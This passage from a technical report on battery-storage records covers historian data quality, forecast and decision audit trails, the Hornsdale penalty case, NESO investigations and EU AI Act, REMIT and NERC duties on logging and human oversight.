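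An owner with only one larger plant has until the end of 2028. Owners of existing plants can request more time if, for example, supply delays prevent them from installing the equipment. *August 2026 NERC Update* (Henry, 2026) still listed PRC-028-1 as the approved version, although NERC was revising the companion standard on riding through disturbances.

A battery that enters commercial operation now must have working recorders from its first day, while one that opened in 2021 may have until 2030 to comply. Older inverters must log fault codes only if they can, so some of the gaps found in California could remain.

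The standard has other limits. If an inverter's clock is off by 100 milliseconds, the error is longer than the entire March 2022 fault, making it hard to tell which of two inverters tripped first. The 20-day period is also short. ENTSO-E's expert panel began investigating the Iberian blackout on 12 May 2025, two weeks after it happened, according to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout*. Under a 20-day rule, the panel would have had less than a week to request the files before owners could delete them.

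PRC-028 does not require owners to record state of charge or setpoints. Faster recordings would probably have shown whether Plant C's inverters had tripped, but anyone checking the owner's claim that the battery was nearly full would still have needed the historian.

### Choosing resolution, tolerance and storage time

| Choice | Benefit | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Faster scans | Catches shorter events | More traffic and work for site controllers |
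| Smaller tolerance | Preserves small deviations | More stored readings, including noise |
| Longer storage | Covers late disputes and slow battery ageing | Disk space, backups and upkeep of old files |
| Disturbance recorders | Show how the plant behaved during a fault | New equipment, accurate clocks and possible outages for installation |

At 16 bytes per reading, 1,000 tags scanned every four seconds produce about 126 GB a year without compression, and scanning every second raises this to about 500 GB. Either amount fits on an ordinary disk, so there is little reason to compress the few tags that matter most in a dispute, such as power, state of charge, setpoint and control mode. An owner can turn off compression for these tags and leave it on for thousands of slowly changing temperatures.

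If a site compresses its power readings, the tolerance should reflect how people will use them. AVEVA's *CompDev, CompDevPercent, CompMax, and CompMin* (2024) suggests starting with the instrument's precision, or 1% to 2% of the measuring range. For a battery that runs between −50 and +50 MW, 1% to 2% is 1 to 2 MW. A 2 MW error could decide whether a battery appears to have strayed from its setpoint by more than the Texas limit of 3% or 3 MW.

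Keeping fast recordings for twenty days may satisfy PRC-028, but an owner can automatically copy any file from a disturbance to longer-term storage. Deleting a two-second fault recording frees almost no space. Other legal duties may require the owner to keep other records longer.

### Signs of a misleading record

A flat line on a chart can mean that the battery was steady, the meter had frozen or the link had failed. AVEVA's historian has a setting for the longest time between stored values, with a recommended maximum of eight hours, but the archive does not check whether a tag has stopped receiving readings. If no new reading arrives, the archive stores nothing, and a chart may extend the last value.

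Stale values marked "good" are harder to catch because the quality flag does not identify them. The software in *Stale Data Detection* checks whether a value has changed by a minimum amount within a set time. It ignores values near zero because equipment that is switched off normally reads near zero. A meter that froze at zero would therefore go undetected even if the battery had started to discharge.

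Comparing related tags can reveal faulty battery readings. If a 100 MWh battery discharges at 50 MW for five minutes, its state of charge should fall by about four percentage points. If the recorded value hasn't changed, at least one of the readings is probably wrong. Heartbeat counters can also reveal a dead link.

This kind of monitoring is far from universal. *Multiple incidents impacting NEM SCADA* (2024), by the Australian market operator AEMO, reviewed 18 failures in the country's grid data systems, none of them specific to batteries. Five triggered no alarm, so control room staff had to spot the problem themselves. AEMO recommends monitoring both heartbeats and stale data.

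Perfectly straight slopes are a sign of heavy compression, since real measurements nearly always fluctuate a little. Thornhill and colleagues used this to build a test that counts how often the change from one reading to the next stays exactly the same. An analyst can use it to estimate how many readings are missing from a file without having access to the original historian.

An investigator can check for a shifted clock by comparing the timestamps of an event that every device should have recorded, such as a sudden drop in frequency. A gap that grows from day to day suggests a drifting clock, and a gap of whole hours suggests a time zone error. In the NERC and WECC report, the chart of Plant A's output in March starts at 3:03 pm, although the fault happened at 6:03 pm. The report does not explain the difference, but software that treated Pacific times as Eastern and converted them to Pacific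 would produce the same three-hour shift.

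## Keeping an audit trail of forecasts, advice and commands

A data historian can show that a battery discharged 50 MWh at three o'clock and ran short in the evening, but not whether discharging it was a mistake. The engineer's choice was sensible if the latest forecast at three o'clock predicted plenty of wind for the evening, but careless if it already showed a shortage. The measurements are identical in both cases, so a reviewer also has to find out what the engineer could have known at the time.

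Knowing the outcome makes it harder to judge a past dispatch decision fairly. NESO's *Dispatch Transparency Forum* (2026) acknowledges this problem in its own dispatch statistics, which assume perfect hindsight.

A British review now under way has to reconstruct control-room decisions for the whole grid, not just for batteries. EconoTimes' *Britain's Grid Inquiry Finds No Evidence Staff Were Told to Hide Records* (2026) reports that on 23 June 2026, during a heatwave, grid frequency stayed below NESO's normal lower bound of 49.8 Hz for extended periods of the evening, though within statutory limits. Ofgem's *Post-event regulatory review of the operation and management of the electricity system* (2026) sets out the terms of reference. They cover NESO's operating plans from the day ahead to real time, when the extent of the problem became apparent, and the basis for each decision. They also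 cover whether the control room had enough time and information to take the actions that look right in hindsight. Reviewers cannot settle any of these questions from frequency and power readings alone.

### When a forecast was issued and when it applies

A forecast's issue time is when the forecaster produced it, and its valid time is the moment it describes. Suppose a forecaster issues four forecasts of the shortfall at 18:00:

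| Issue time | Valid time | Forecast shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | 18:00 | 20 MW |
| 14:00 | 18:00 | 35 MW |
| 16:30 | 18:00 | 60 MW |
| 17:30 | 18:00 | 80 MW |

If a database stores only the latest forecast for 18:00, a reviewer cannot see what earlier forecasts showed. For example, an engineer might commit a battery at 15:00 based on a forecast shortfall of 35 MW, which a later forecast raises to 80 MW. A reviewer who sees only the later figure could conclude that the engineer ignored an 80 MW shortfall, although nobody had predicted it at 15:00. Overwriting can also protect a careless engineer, because a final forecast of 10 MW would erase the earlier warning.

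Overwriting old forecasts makes forecasters look more accurate, because the version issued just before an event is usually the best. Ofgem wants NESO to compare its forecast errors during the heatwave with its average errors in similar conditions. The comparison is fair only if the forecasts were issued equally far ahead, so NESO needs the old versions.

The arrival time also matters. If a failed transfer delayed the 14:00 forecast until 15:10, the engineer would still have been using the 10:00 forecast at 15:00.

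Keeping every version of a forecast takes little storage space. A forecast that covers the next 24 hours in five-minute steps has 288 values. Issuing a new one every five minutes produces 288 × 288 = 82,944 values a day, which at 16 bytes each is less than half a gigabyte a year.

Plant owners' declarations need the same treatment. The Federal Court of Australia's *Australian Energy Regulator v Pelican Point Power Ltd (No 3)* (2024) concerned a gas plant whose owner told the market operator, AEMO, on 27 January 2017 that 224 MW would be available on 8 February. The figure later rose to 320 MW, and the court found that the owner failed to notify AEMO promptly on or after 3 February. It imposed a penalty of A$900,000 for this and other breaches. A database that kept only the latest figure for 8 February would not show what AEMO believed on 4 February.

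### The fields that link a decision

A decision record connects the forecasts to the advice, the advice to the engineer's action, and the action to what the battery did.

| Field | What to store | What a reviewer cannot tell without it |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Forecasts, prices, network limits and battery data, each with its version and arrival time | Whether the advice used old or wrong data |
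| Model and settings | Software version, constraints, and any limits that people had entered | Whether an update or a setting changed the result |
| Advice shown | The values and warnings on the screen | Whether the engineer could have seen the problem |
| Alternatives | Other options the software offered, with their costs | Whether a better choice was available |
| Action and reason | Who accepted, changed or rejected the advice, and why | Whether the engineer knew something the software did not |
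| Command | The exact setpoint or limit, its duration and its destination | Whether the right instruction went to the right battery |
| Response | Acceptance or rejection, then measured power and energy | Whether the battery obeyed |

Every entry needs a shared identifier, such as the number of the optimiser run or the command. Without one, an investigator has to match entries by time, which becomes guesswork when the software sends 200 commands in the same second.

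The record should include what the screen displayed, even if the same values exist in a database, because a display can freeze while the database keeps updating. Saving the displayed values is simpler than working out later which ones the engineer saw.

Decisions to do nothing are easy to miss. NESO's research on dispatch reasoning defines a decision as issuing a Bid Offer Acceptance, an instruction in the Balancing Mechanism. This makes decisions easy to count, but it omits cases where an engineer considers a cheap battery and chooses not to use it. A log should therefore record each time an engineer dismisses advice or lets it expire.

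### One override as a timed record

The 100 MW battery in the override example held 120 MWh at three o'clock, with a floor of 20 MWh and 50 MWh due from half past five. Its audit trail for that day might look like this:

| Time | Entry |
|---|---|
| 14:20:00 | Forecaster issues solar forecast version 171 |
| 14:50:00 | Forecaster issues version 172, which is 100 MW lower from 15:00 |
| 14:51:00 | Version 172 appears on the engineer's weather screen |
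| 14:55:00 | Optimiser run 4412 starts with version 171 and advises 0 MW |
| 14:56:30 | Version 172 reaches the optimiser |
| 14:58:10 | Engineer previews 100 MW for 45 minutes; screen warns of a 25 MWh shortfall from 17:30 and offers 66 MW for 45 minutes or 100 MW for 30 minutes |
| 14:58:40 | Engineer previews 100 MW for 30 minutes; screen shows 50 MWh left above the floor, give or take 10 MWh |
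| 14:58:50 | Engineer confirms. Code: "forecast change". Note: "Cloud early. Gas unit can cover from 15:30." |
| 15:00:00 | Software sends command 88213: 100 MW for 1,800 seconds, then 0 MW |
| 15:00:01 | Site accepts the command |
| 15:00:09 | Measured output reaches 100 MW |
| 15:30:05 | Output returns to 0 MW; estimated energy is 70 MWh |
| 17:30:00 | Evening delivery starts at 100 MW |
| 17:54:00 | Site controller corrects its energy estimate from 30 to 20 MWh and stops at the floor, having delivered 40 of the 50 MWh |

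The fuller record shows that the chosen command should have left exactly enough energy for later, but the estimate of stored energy was 10 MWh too high. It also shows that the engineer overrode advice the optimiser had calculated from an old forecast. From the historian data alone, it would look as though the engineer had used up energy the battery needed later.

Software can write every entry here except the reason code and the note. The engineer's own contribution took perhaps ten seconds.

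### Protecting entries from later changes

Append-only storage lets people add entries but not change or delete them. To correct a mistake, someone adds a new entry that refers to the old one. This would help with the New England problem described earlier, where staff correcting a unit's status may have to enter the previous day's date. An append-only trail would keep the time of the correction alongside the date they entered.

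Someone with control of the underlying storage could still alter an old entry. A hash chain makes such a change detectable. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program calculates from data, and even a tiny change to the data produces a different fingerprint. Each entry's hash also covers the hash before it:

*hash of entry 5 = H(contents of entry 5, hash of entry 4)*

If someone changes the recorded 15:00:00 command from 100 MW to 60 MW, its hash no longer matches the one used in the next entry. Anyone who recalculates the chain will find the mismatch.

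An administrator who can rewrite the whole database could change an entry and recalculate all the later hashes to match. The control room can guard against this by sending its latest hash every hour to an outside body, such as the regulator or an auditor. Any change to entries made before the last transfer would then create a mismatch with the hash held outside. Later entries could still be changed undetected, so sending the hash more often leaves fewer of them unprotected.

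Separate access rights make it harder to tamper with the audit trail. Engineers can add decisions, administrators can maintain the trail's storage without writing decisions, and auditors can only read. Shared logins undermine this arrangement. If a desk stays logged in through a shift handover, the trail will record the next engineer's commands under the previous engineer's name.

None of these measures can prove that an entry was true when someone made it. A hash chain will preserve a false reason, a faulty sensor reading or a time from a wrong clock, and it cannot reveal a conversation that nobody logged. Numbering the commands consecutively and comparing them with each battery site's own log would expose missing commands, but missing reasons are much harder to find.

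NESO's *Investigation following alleged whistleblowing* (2026) lists claims that the operator had altered operational records to avoid scrutiny under freedom of information law. Another claim was that senior managers had told control room staff to keep "live documents" without version histories, leaving no audit trail. A minister told Parliament that NESO denied instructing employees to avoid retaining records, according to Westminster Brief's *National Energy System Operator*. EconoTimes reported on 19 October that the law firm Eversheds Sutherland had interviewed 36 witnesses and found no evidence that anyone had told staff to delete, alter or suppress records.

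A hash chain could quickly show whether anyone had altered a log entry, but investigators would still have to interview staff to learn whether anyone had discouraged them from making entries.

### The Hornsdale Power Reserve's 690 offers

The Hornsdale Power Reserve, a battery in South Australia, shows why an accurate log of commands may not be enough. In 2019 it had a capacity of 100 MW, and AEMO paid its owner for contingency services, which meant keeping the battery ready to correct large frequency deviations. The facts below come from the Federal Court of Australia's judgment in *Australian Energy Regulator v Hornsdale Power Reserve Pty Ltd* (2022), which relied on a statement agreed by the regulator and the owner.

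At 10:05 on 23 July 2019, Tesla, which helped to operate and maintain the battery, updated its firmware. The update changed the droop setting from the 1.7% agreed with AEMO to 3.7%. A higher droop means a weaker response to the same change in frequency. The normal band ended at 49.85 Hz, and the owner had registered the battery to deliver 41 MW at 49.5 Hz. The court's figures fit this calculation:

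*At 1.7% droop: (49.85 − 49.50) ÷ (0.017 × 50) × 100 MW = 41 MW*

*At 3.7% droop: (49.85 − 49.50) ÷ (0.037 × 50) × 100 MW = 19 MW*

The owner kept offering the old amounts for almost four months. It made 690 offers that did not reflect what the battery could do, half for raising frequency and half for lowering it. It failed to comply with 185,738 of AEMO's dispatch instructions because each required the battery to be ready to provide more than it could.

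Nobody noticed the wrong setting for 11 weeks, because a battery on standby looks the same whether or not its settings are right. On 9 October the Kogan Creek power station in Queensland tripped and the frequency fell. Hornsdale's response helped restore it but could not exceed 46% of the amount AEMO had enabled. AEMO analysed the event and told the owner on 12 November. Tesla corrected the setting two days later, and on 20 November it identified the July update as the cause.

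The owner had a compliance programme that called for an analysis after significant grid events. However, it had not identified changes to the frequency settings as a risk, so it did not test the battery after the update. The court also found that the owner had not sufficiently monitored the battery's response using high-speed data. The owner later introduced automatic alarms, checks after firmware updates and a test of the frequency response at least once a week.

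The Australian Energy Regulator (2022) announced a penalty of A$900,000, which the two sides had jointly proposed and the court accepted as appropriate. The owner had received about A$6.4 million for contingency services during the period and repaid about A$3.4 million. The court took into account that the breaches were inadvertent, did not involve senior management and caused no actual loss. The owner's managing director also called the failure accidental and blamed a defective firmware upgrade, according to Energy-Storage.news' *Hornsdale Power Reserve issued with penalty for failure to deliver contingency services* (2022).

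A tamper-proof log of the offers and instructions would have preserved 690 inaccurate offers without showing that anything was wrong. An entry for the change of droop from 1.7% to 3.7% at 10:05 on 23 July would have been more useful, because software that compared each new setting with the registered value could have raised an alarm that morning. An audit trail should therefore record a firmware update as a decision, including the old and new settings, who approved it and the result of a test afterwards.

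### Reason codes, free text and the burden of logging

An engineer can record a reason by choosing a code from a list or by writing a note. Choosing a code takes a second or two, and codes are easy to count. If "battery rejected instruction" appears 40 times in a week for one site, somebody should investigate. National Grid ESO used reason categories in a weekly public dataset of its balancing actions, introduced under a plan for 2020–21.

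A fixed list of codes cannot cover every case, and a busy engineer may pick the first one that seems close enough. When market participants asked for more tags to explain why engineers had chosen more expensive units, National Grid ESO said it had no plans to change the categories. A long list is not necessarily better, because people take longer to search it and are less likely to choose consistently.

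Free text can capture things the list's designers did not foresee, but it takes longer to write and is harder to analyse. A 2025 independent review of NESO's control room recommended a language-processing tool for free text, and software to fill in reports automatically and check them for missing or wrong data. Such software could suggest a code for each note, as long as the original note stays in the record.

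A short list of codes with an optional note is probably the best compromise. The note could be required when the engineer chooses "other" or goes ahead despite a warning. If "other" makes up a third of all entries, the list needs revising.

Even ten seconds per decision becomes a lot of work. For the 200,000 balancing actions NESO took in June 2026, it would amount to:

*200,000 × 10 seconds = 556 hours*

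June has 720 hours, so one engineer would have spent more than three-quarters of the month entering reasons. Asking for a reason for only 5% of actions would cut this to about 28 hours.

Departures from the software's advice are the obvious 5% of decisions to require reasons for, but engineers would then have a small incentive to accept bad advice, because accepting it takes one click and rejecting it requires an explanation. Asking for reasons for a random sample of acceptances would weaken that incentive and give reviewers some evidence of why engineers agreed with the software.

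Detailed logs also let managers watch their staff closely. A record of every click could help identify a confusing screen, but a manager could also use it to rank engineers by speed or build a disciplinary case. Engineers who expect this may write bland notes or discuss difficult decisions by telephone. Ofgem's review offers anonymous interviews so that control room staff can speak without fear of retribution, and it permits redactions in the published report to protect individuals' identities.

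The log should keep names, because an investigator may need to question the person who made a decision. A control room could show only job roles in routine reports and restrict access to the names. It should also tell staff in advance who may look up a name and why. A good argument against using the log to rank staff performance is that staff would probably record their reasons less honestly.

### NESO's plans to log reasons and its project to infer them

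At its January 2026 forum, NESO presented plans for new control room systems to record key decision points, the actions taken and their rationale. The slides do not define a "key" decision or give a date for these systems. The plans came from a wider exercise in which NESO consulted 80 control room specialists and identified 180 potential changes, so logging has to compete with many other projects.

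NESO has also tried to work out engineers' reasons from data. NESO's *Dispatch Transparency Methodology* gives a budget of £1 million for the project of the same name, which began in November 2024. One aim was to explain skips, where NESO takes a more expensive balancing action although a cheaper feasible one is available.

Researchers first build models that predict the number and volume of instructions engineers will issue. Once the predictions are accurate enough, the researchers use statistical methods to find which factors affect the predictions most. NESO's *NIA Project Annual Progress Report Document* (2025) calls this an indirect way to examine decisions and says that more direct methods would be impractical, time-consuming and expensive, given the number of instructions in a shift.

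The project selected gradient-boosted trees and foundation models. Gradient-boosted trees combine many small decision trees, each of which corrects errors left by the previous ones. Foundation models learn general patterns from large amounts of data before researchers adapt them to a particular task. In May 2025, NESO judged generative AI, including large language models, unsuitable because it was not yet mature enough with time series, though this may not hold for current models.

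The project was originally also meant to lead to a tool for explaining recent skips to engineers in near real time. After hearing from control room staff, NESO decided that the trial version should analyse decisions at the end of a shift or over a longer period. It expected to spend six months building this version, starting in June 2025.

This approach can find patterns across far more decisions than anyone could explain by hand. But a factor that predicts a decision may not be the reason for it. Suppose engineers often pass over a certain battery between 5 and 7 p.m. because its telemetry fails when the local network is busy. A model without telemetry data might attribute the skips to the time of day, but an engineer could record the real reason in a short note.

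NESO is right that nobody can write a note for every instruction. But engineers could directly log a few hundred important or unusual decisions, and researchers could use those records to test the model. If the model's explanation for a skip is wind forecasts but the engineer noted a failed link, the researchers will know that an input is missing.

### Reconstructing an event

An investigator who wants to explain a bad outcome, such as the battery that delivered only 40 of its 50 MWh, can work through these steps:

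1. Stop automatic deletion and copy the records. Ofgem's list for the June event includes emails, chat messages, document version histories, call recordings and operational logs.
2. Ask the people involved for their own accounts before they see the assembled timeline, which could influence their memories.
3. Align the clocks, using an event that every device recorded, and put all the entries in one sequence.
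4. For each decision, find the latest version of every input that had arrived by then, and recreate the screen.
5. Rerun the optimiser with the software version, settings and inputs it used at the time. The result should match the recorded advice.
6. Rerun it with one input changed at a time to measure the effect of each error.
7. Compare the command sent with the command received and the measured response.

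For the battery in the example, the reruns might give these results:

| Inputs for the rerun | Advice | What the investigator learns |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly those of 14:55, with solar forecast 171 | 0 MW | The record is complete enough to reproduce the advice |
| The same, but with solar forecast 172 | 100 MW for 30 minutes | The late forecast accounts for the poor advice |
| Forecast 172 and the corrected energy figure | 80 MW for 30 minutes | The energy estimate accounts for the evening shortfall |

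The first two reruns use only information that existed at 14:55. The third uses the corrected energy figure, which came three hours later, so it helps explain the shortfall but is no basis for blaming the engineer.

The investigator can then check each possible cause separately:

| Possible cause | Evidence to check | Finding in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | The version available at the time, compared with the outcome | Version 172 predicted the solar drop |
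| Software | Whether the rerun matches, and whether the settings were right | The optimiser worked correctly on the data it had |
| Communication | Issue and arrival times; commands sent and received | Version 172 reached the optimiser 6.5 minutes after issue |
| Equipment | Measured response, settings and corrected estimates | The site overestimated its stored energy by 10 MWh |
| Human | Information on the screen, time available and recorded reason | The engineer chose a command that left no margin for a known uncertainty |

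Tracing the outcome to an engineer's decision does not prove that the engineer made an error. Keeping another 10 MWh for the evening would have meant delivering less at three o'clock, when the grid also needed energy. The investigator has to ask what a competent engineer would have done with the same information on screen and the same two minutes to decide. A finding of human error should also have its own evidence. If investigators assign it whenever the other checks find no cause, they will blame engineers for faults that the logs failed to capture.

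A rerun may not reproduce the original advice. Some optimisers stop after a fixed time and return the best solution found so far, so a faster computer may give a different answer. Two batteries with equal prices may also swap places in the results. If a forecasting model has learned from new data since the event, the investigator needs a copy of the old model. Storing the original advice as well as its inputs lets the investigator see these differences.

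The investigator's independence affects how much others will trust the result. NESO is leading the review of what it did in June, though Ofgem requires the review team to work separately from other NESO staff and report to a committee of non-executive directors. Ofgem also chairs an oversight group and can interview control room staff itself. The review team must submit its final report by 11 December, and Ofgem aims to publish its conclusions on grid security by 31 January 2027.

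## Meeting the legal duties on oversight and records

Many of the records described so far are good practice rather than legal duties. The legal duties depend on where the battery is and what its software does. A company that trades a battery by algorithm in the European Union must keep certain records for five years. In the United States, grid control rooms can delete operator logs after 90 days under the main reliability standard that applies to them.

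### When the EU AI Act covers a battery

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Under Annex III, these include AI systems intended as safety components in the management and operation of electricity supply. Battery software falls into this category only if it is an AI system, is a safety component and, on the European Commission's reading, is part of the operations of a "critical entity".

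Under the Act, an AI system infers from its inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. Ordinary frequency response follows a fixed droop setting and involves no such inference, so it is probably outside the Act. Conventional optimisation is harder to classify. Commission guidelines from 2025 exclude some well-established optimisation methods from the definition, but a list of AI technologies added to the Act in 2026 includes systems based on "search and optimisation". A program that learns to forecast prices and then chooses setpoints is very likely an AI system.

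A critical entity is an organisation that a member state has formally identified as providing an essential service. Member states had until 17 July 2026 to identify them. Energy storage is on the list of essential services, according to the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), so a state can designate a battery company. The law firm McCann FitzGerald points out in its *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) that the same software is out of scope when a company without this status uses it. The operators of two identical 100 MW batteries on neighbouring sites could therefore have different duties. The software vendor may not know which customers are critical entities, because they do not have to disclose their status and can instead require compliance in the purchase contract.

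These guidelines are still a draft. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) notes that they are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Florence School of Regulation's *The AI Act in the electricity sector* expected the final version by the end of 2026.

### What Articles 12, 14, 19 and 26 require

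| Article | Who has the duty | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider (usually the software vendor) | The system can log events automatically throughout its life |
| 14 | Provider | People can effectively oversee the system while it runs |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months |
| 26 | Deployer (the company using the system) | Assign competent people to oversight, monitor the system, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months |

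Article 14 requires much of what a good display and override already provide. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, notice anomalies, interpret its output, and disregard or reverse that output. They must also be able to stop the system in a safe state, which for a large battery fleet may mean ramping power down gradually rather than cutting it to zero instantly. The Article does not require a person to approve each command, so batch approval or preset limits can comply if they suit the risk.

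It also requires the design to help people stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. A warning in a manual would do little to help an engineer who has 30 seconds to check 200 instructions, though it might satisfy a lenient reading of this clause.

The logs required by Article 12 must help people identify risks and monitor the system in use, but the Act does not list the fields they must contain for electricity. A vendor could plausibly comply without storing the forecast version behind each setpoint or the operator's reason for rejecting that setpoint. A battery company buying a system should therefore specify those fields in the contract. It should also secure access to the logs, because it may have almost none of its own if the vendor hosts the optimiser.

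Under Article 26, the people assigned to oversight need competence, training, authority and support. An operator who must telephone a manager before overriding the software arguably lacks the authority. If the deployer has reason to think the system presents a risk to health or safety, it must suspend use and inform the vendor. It must also tell affected workers before it introduces a high-risk system at their workplace. If an incident seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure, the provider must report it to the authorities no later than two days after becoming aware of it.

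### How the Digital Omnibus changed the timetable

All these duties were to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems in Annex III. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026. The EU gave delays in technical standards and national supervision as the main reasons for the postponement. The Omnibus did not change the text of Articles 12, 14, 19 or 26.

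A high-risk system already in use before 2 December 2027 is exempt until its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. A battery company could install an optimiser in November 2027 and run it for years without having to comply. But trading software changes often, and it is unclear how much retraining or redesign would end the exemption. A company relying on the exemption would need a dated record of each software version.

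Since February 2025, companies have had to address their staff's AI literacy, even if the AI they use is not high-risk. The Omnibus softened this duty, so companies must take measures to support AI literacy but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

### Economic optimiser or safety component?

For most battery software, classification depends on the meaning of "safety component". The Act's definition covers any component intended to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, and any other component whose failure would endanger people or property.

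The Omnibus added an exclusion from safety-component status for AI systems used solely for non-safety aspects of functions such as performance optimisation, and a trading optimiser seems to fit it well. But the next paragraph of the law restores that status to any AI system whose failure would endanger health and safety, so the exclusion does not settle cases where that danger is unclear.

The Commission's draft guidelines support treating optimisers as ordinary software. To count as a safety component, a system must directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure, so systems that merely improve efficiency or cost are excluded. One excluded example is an AI system that forecasts grid imbalances under human supervision. The Commission accepts that a malfunction could lead to poor dispatch and affect grid stability, but considers the link to harm too indirect. It also tells readers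 to take account of backup systems, which for a battery include its battery management system and the grid's automatic reserves.

Continental Europe's fastest frequency reserve, about 3,000 MW, is large compared with one battery. A 50 MW battery that charges when it should discharge creates an error of 100 MW, about 3% of that reserve.

The argument is weaker for a large fleet. Suppose one vendor's program controls 2,000 MW of batteries, and a faulty update reverses the sign of every setpoint during the evening peak, so the batteries charge at full power instead of discharging. The error is then 4,000 MW, more than the reserve can cover, and a blackout could endanger people who depend on medical equipment at home. On a literal reading, the program's failure would endanger health and safety, even though its purpose was to make money. The Commission published its draft guidelines two months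 before the EU adopted the Omnibus, so the final version may have to address this wording more directly.

According to the Florence School of Regulation, stakeholders and researchers have often called the definition too narrow because it may leave out uses such as managing demand. By contrast, the EU's lawmakers argued in the Omnibus that the old definition risked classifying systems as high-risk without good reason. If every program that could contribute to a blackout were high-risk, the class would include many forecasting tools, and vendors might delay useful corrections to avoid new compliance work.

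The draft's examples are difficult to reconcile. The draft treats AI that detects anomalies in grid data as high-risk when it supports decisions on critical functions, such as grid stability or shutdowns, but not when it detects anomalies for a human operator to check, because it then only enriches the operator's decision. A control room could reasonably describe the same tool either way. Adding a human approval step does not resolve this ambiguity, since the law firm Cuatrecasas reports that human involvement does not prevent a high-risk classification under the draft.

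| Battery software | Likely status if a critical entity uses it |
|---|---|
| Forecasts prices and trades one battery, with independent protection | Not high-risk |
| Learns to detect cell faults and disconnects the affected module | High-risk |
| Warns a control room of possible outages, as one of several safeguards | Not high-risk under the draft |
| Controls thousands of megawatts through one shared program | Unclear |

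An optimiser that also decides when hot cells need lower power no longer serves solely non-safety purposes, even if the vendor's manual says "for revenue optimisation only". The safer design leaves protection to separate controllers and limits how much power one program can change at once. This strengthens the case that the optimiser is not a safety component and makes the fleet less dangerous when the optimiser fails.

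### Algorithmic trading under REMIT

A company that uses a trading optimiser outside the high-risk class still has legal duties in the EU. In 2024, the EU revised REMIT, its regulation against insider trading and manipulation in wholesale energy markets. The new Article 5a covers algorithmic trading, in which a program sets details of an order, such as its price, timing or quantity, with little or no human intervention. The regulation explicitly includes storage operators as market participants.

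ACER, the EU agency for energy regulators, explains which trading tools Article 5a covers in its *Open letter on the notifications of algorithmic trading and direct electronic access* (2024). Programs from outside vendors count, however simple, and so do functions that automatically split an order into smaller ones. A program that only suggests trades does not count if a human trader checks the suggestion and places the order manually. Under the AI Act, however, human approval does not take a system out of the high-risk class.

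A company that trades by algorithm must have controls that keep its systems resilient, apply suitable trading limits and prevent erroneous orders. It must also test and monitor the systems and have a plan for when they fail. The regulation does not give numbers, but for a 50 MW battery with 30 MWh available, sensible controls would reject an order for 500 MW and stop the program from selling 50 MW for a full hour. A generic limit on order size would miss the second error, because catching it requires the battery's energy data.

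Since 7 May 2024, such a company has also had to notify its national regulator and ACER. Most companies can do both through ACER's registration system. In Italy, Romania and Slovenia they notify the national regulator, which counts as notifying ACER too.

The regulator can ask for a description of the trading strategies, the limits on the system, the main controls and the test results. The company must keep records of these for five years, in enough detail for the regulator to check compliance. The records therefore have to include past limits as well as current ones.

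Separate rules require companies to report their orders and trades to ACER. New versions took effect on 29 April 2026 and apply in phases, according to ACER's *REMIT Quarterly* (2026). Investment firms that trade energy derivatives by algorithm may have further duties under financial law.

### A worked case: an override in an EU market

Suppose a Dutch company owns a 50 MW battery and trades it in its own name, using a vendor's algorithm. By 16:10 the algorithm has sold 40 MW for the hour from 18:00 and has an open order to sell another 10 MW. At 16:12 part of the cooling system fails. The operator limits the battery to 20 MW until 22:00, which leaves the company 20 MW short of what it has sold.

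The operator can apply the physical limit at once but must take more care when changing the trades. If news of the fault would be likely to affect prices significantly, it is inside information, and the company has to publish it through an authorised platform. The revised REMIT also treats using inside information to cancel or amend an existing order as insider trading. An override button that instantly limits the battery and withdraws its orders could therefore put the company in breach of this rule.

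A better design would apply the limit immediately, pause new orders and draft the outage notice. The operator or trader could publish the notice, then cancel the 10 MW order and buy back the missing 20 MW. REMIT has an exception for some trades made only to cover the immediate loss from an unplanned outage. The exception lists electricity producers and gas storage operators but not electricity storage, so the company should ask its regulator in advance whether the exception applies to it.

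A loss of 30 MW of capacity may be too small to affect prices in a large market. If the operator had overridden the algorithm only because its price forecast looked wrong, there would be no outage to publish.

| Record | Who is responsible | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Notification of algorithmic trading | Battery company | Due when it engages in such trading; keep proof for five years |
| Strategy, trading limits, controls and tests | Battery company | Five years |
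| Orders and trades, including the cancelled order | Battery company; the exchange supplies data for trades made there | Report to ACER; five years is a sensible period for the company's copy |
| Outage notice, if the fault is inside information | Battery company, through a platform | Publish promptly; keep a copy for five years as a precaution |
| Logs of the AI system, if it is high-risk | Vendor and battery company, each for the logs it controls | At least six months, once the duty applies |
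| The override, its time and its reason | Battery company | No explicit duty in Article 5a; five years is prudent |

Article 5a does not mention individual overrides. But this override changed the amount the algorithm could safely sell, and a regulator asking why the company cancelled an order would need to see the record of it. The operator's name is personal data, so the company needs a reason to keep it for the whole retention period.

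If the company kept its logs for only the AI Act's six-month minimum, a regulator investigating after three years could see the algorithm's general strategy and limits but not the inputs behind its decision at 16:10. Keeping those inputs for five years as well would solve this at little cost.

The duties shift if an optimiser trades in its own name, because it then becomes the market participant for those trades. The battery company has to report faults and overrides to the optimiser quickly. The contract should specify who publishes an outage, because otherwise each company may assume the other has done so.

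### United States: authority to act and 90-day logs

US reliability rules focus on the authority of control room staff. NERC's standard TOP-001 requires transmission operators and balancing authorities, which keep supply and demand in balance, to maintain reliability by acting themselves or instructing others to act. This duty applies even if the optimiser has not yet recommended anything.

A battery's operator must follow such an instruction unless this is physically impossible or would violate safety, equipment, regulatory or statutory requirements, and must report any inability to comply. For example, if an optimiser plans to charge a battery at 50 MW and a transmission operator orders it to stop, the battery's operator cannot continue charging just to avoid losing a profitable trade.

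NERC defines an Operating Instruction as a command from operating personnel. This definition appears to exclude routine setpoints that market software sends automatically, although market rules may still require the battery to follow them. The log should therefore show whether a person or a program issued each command.

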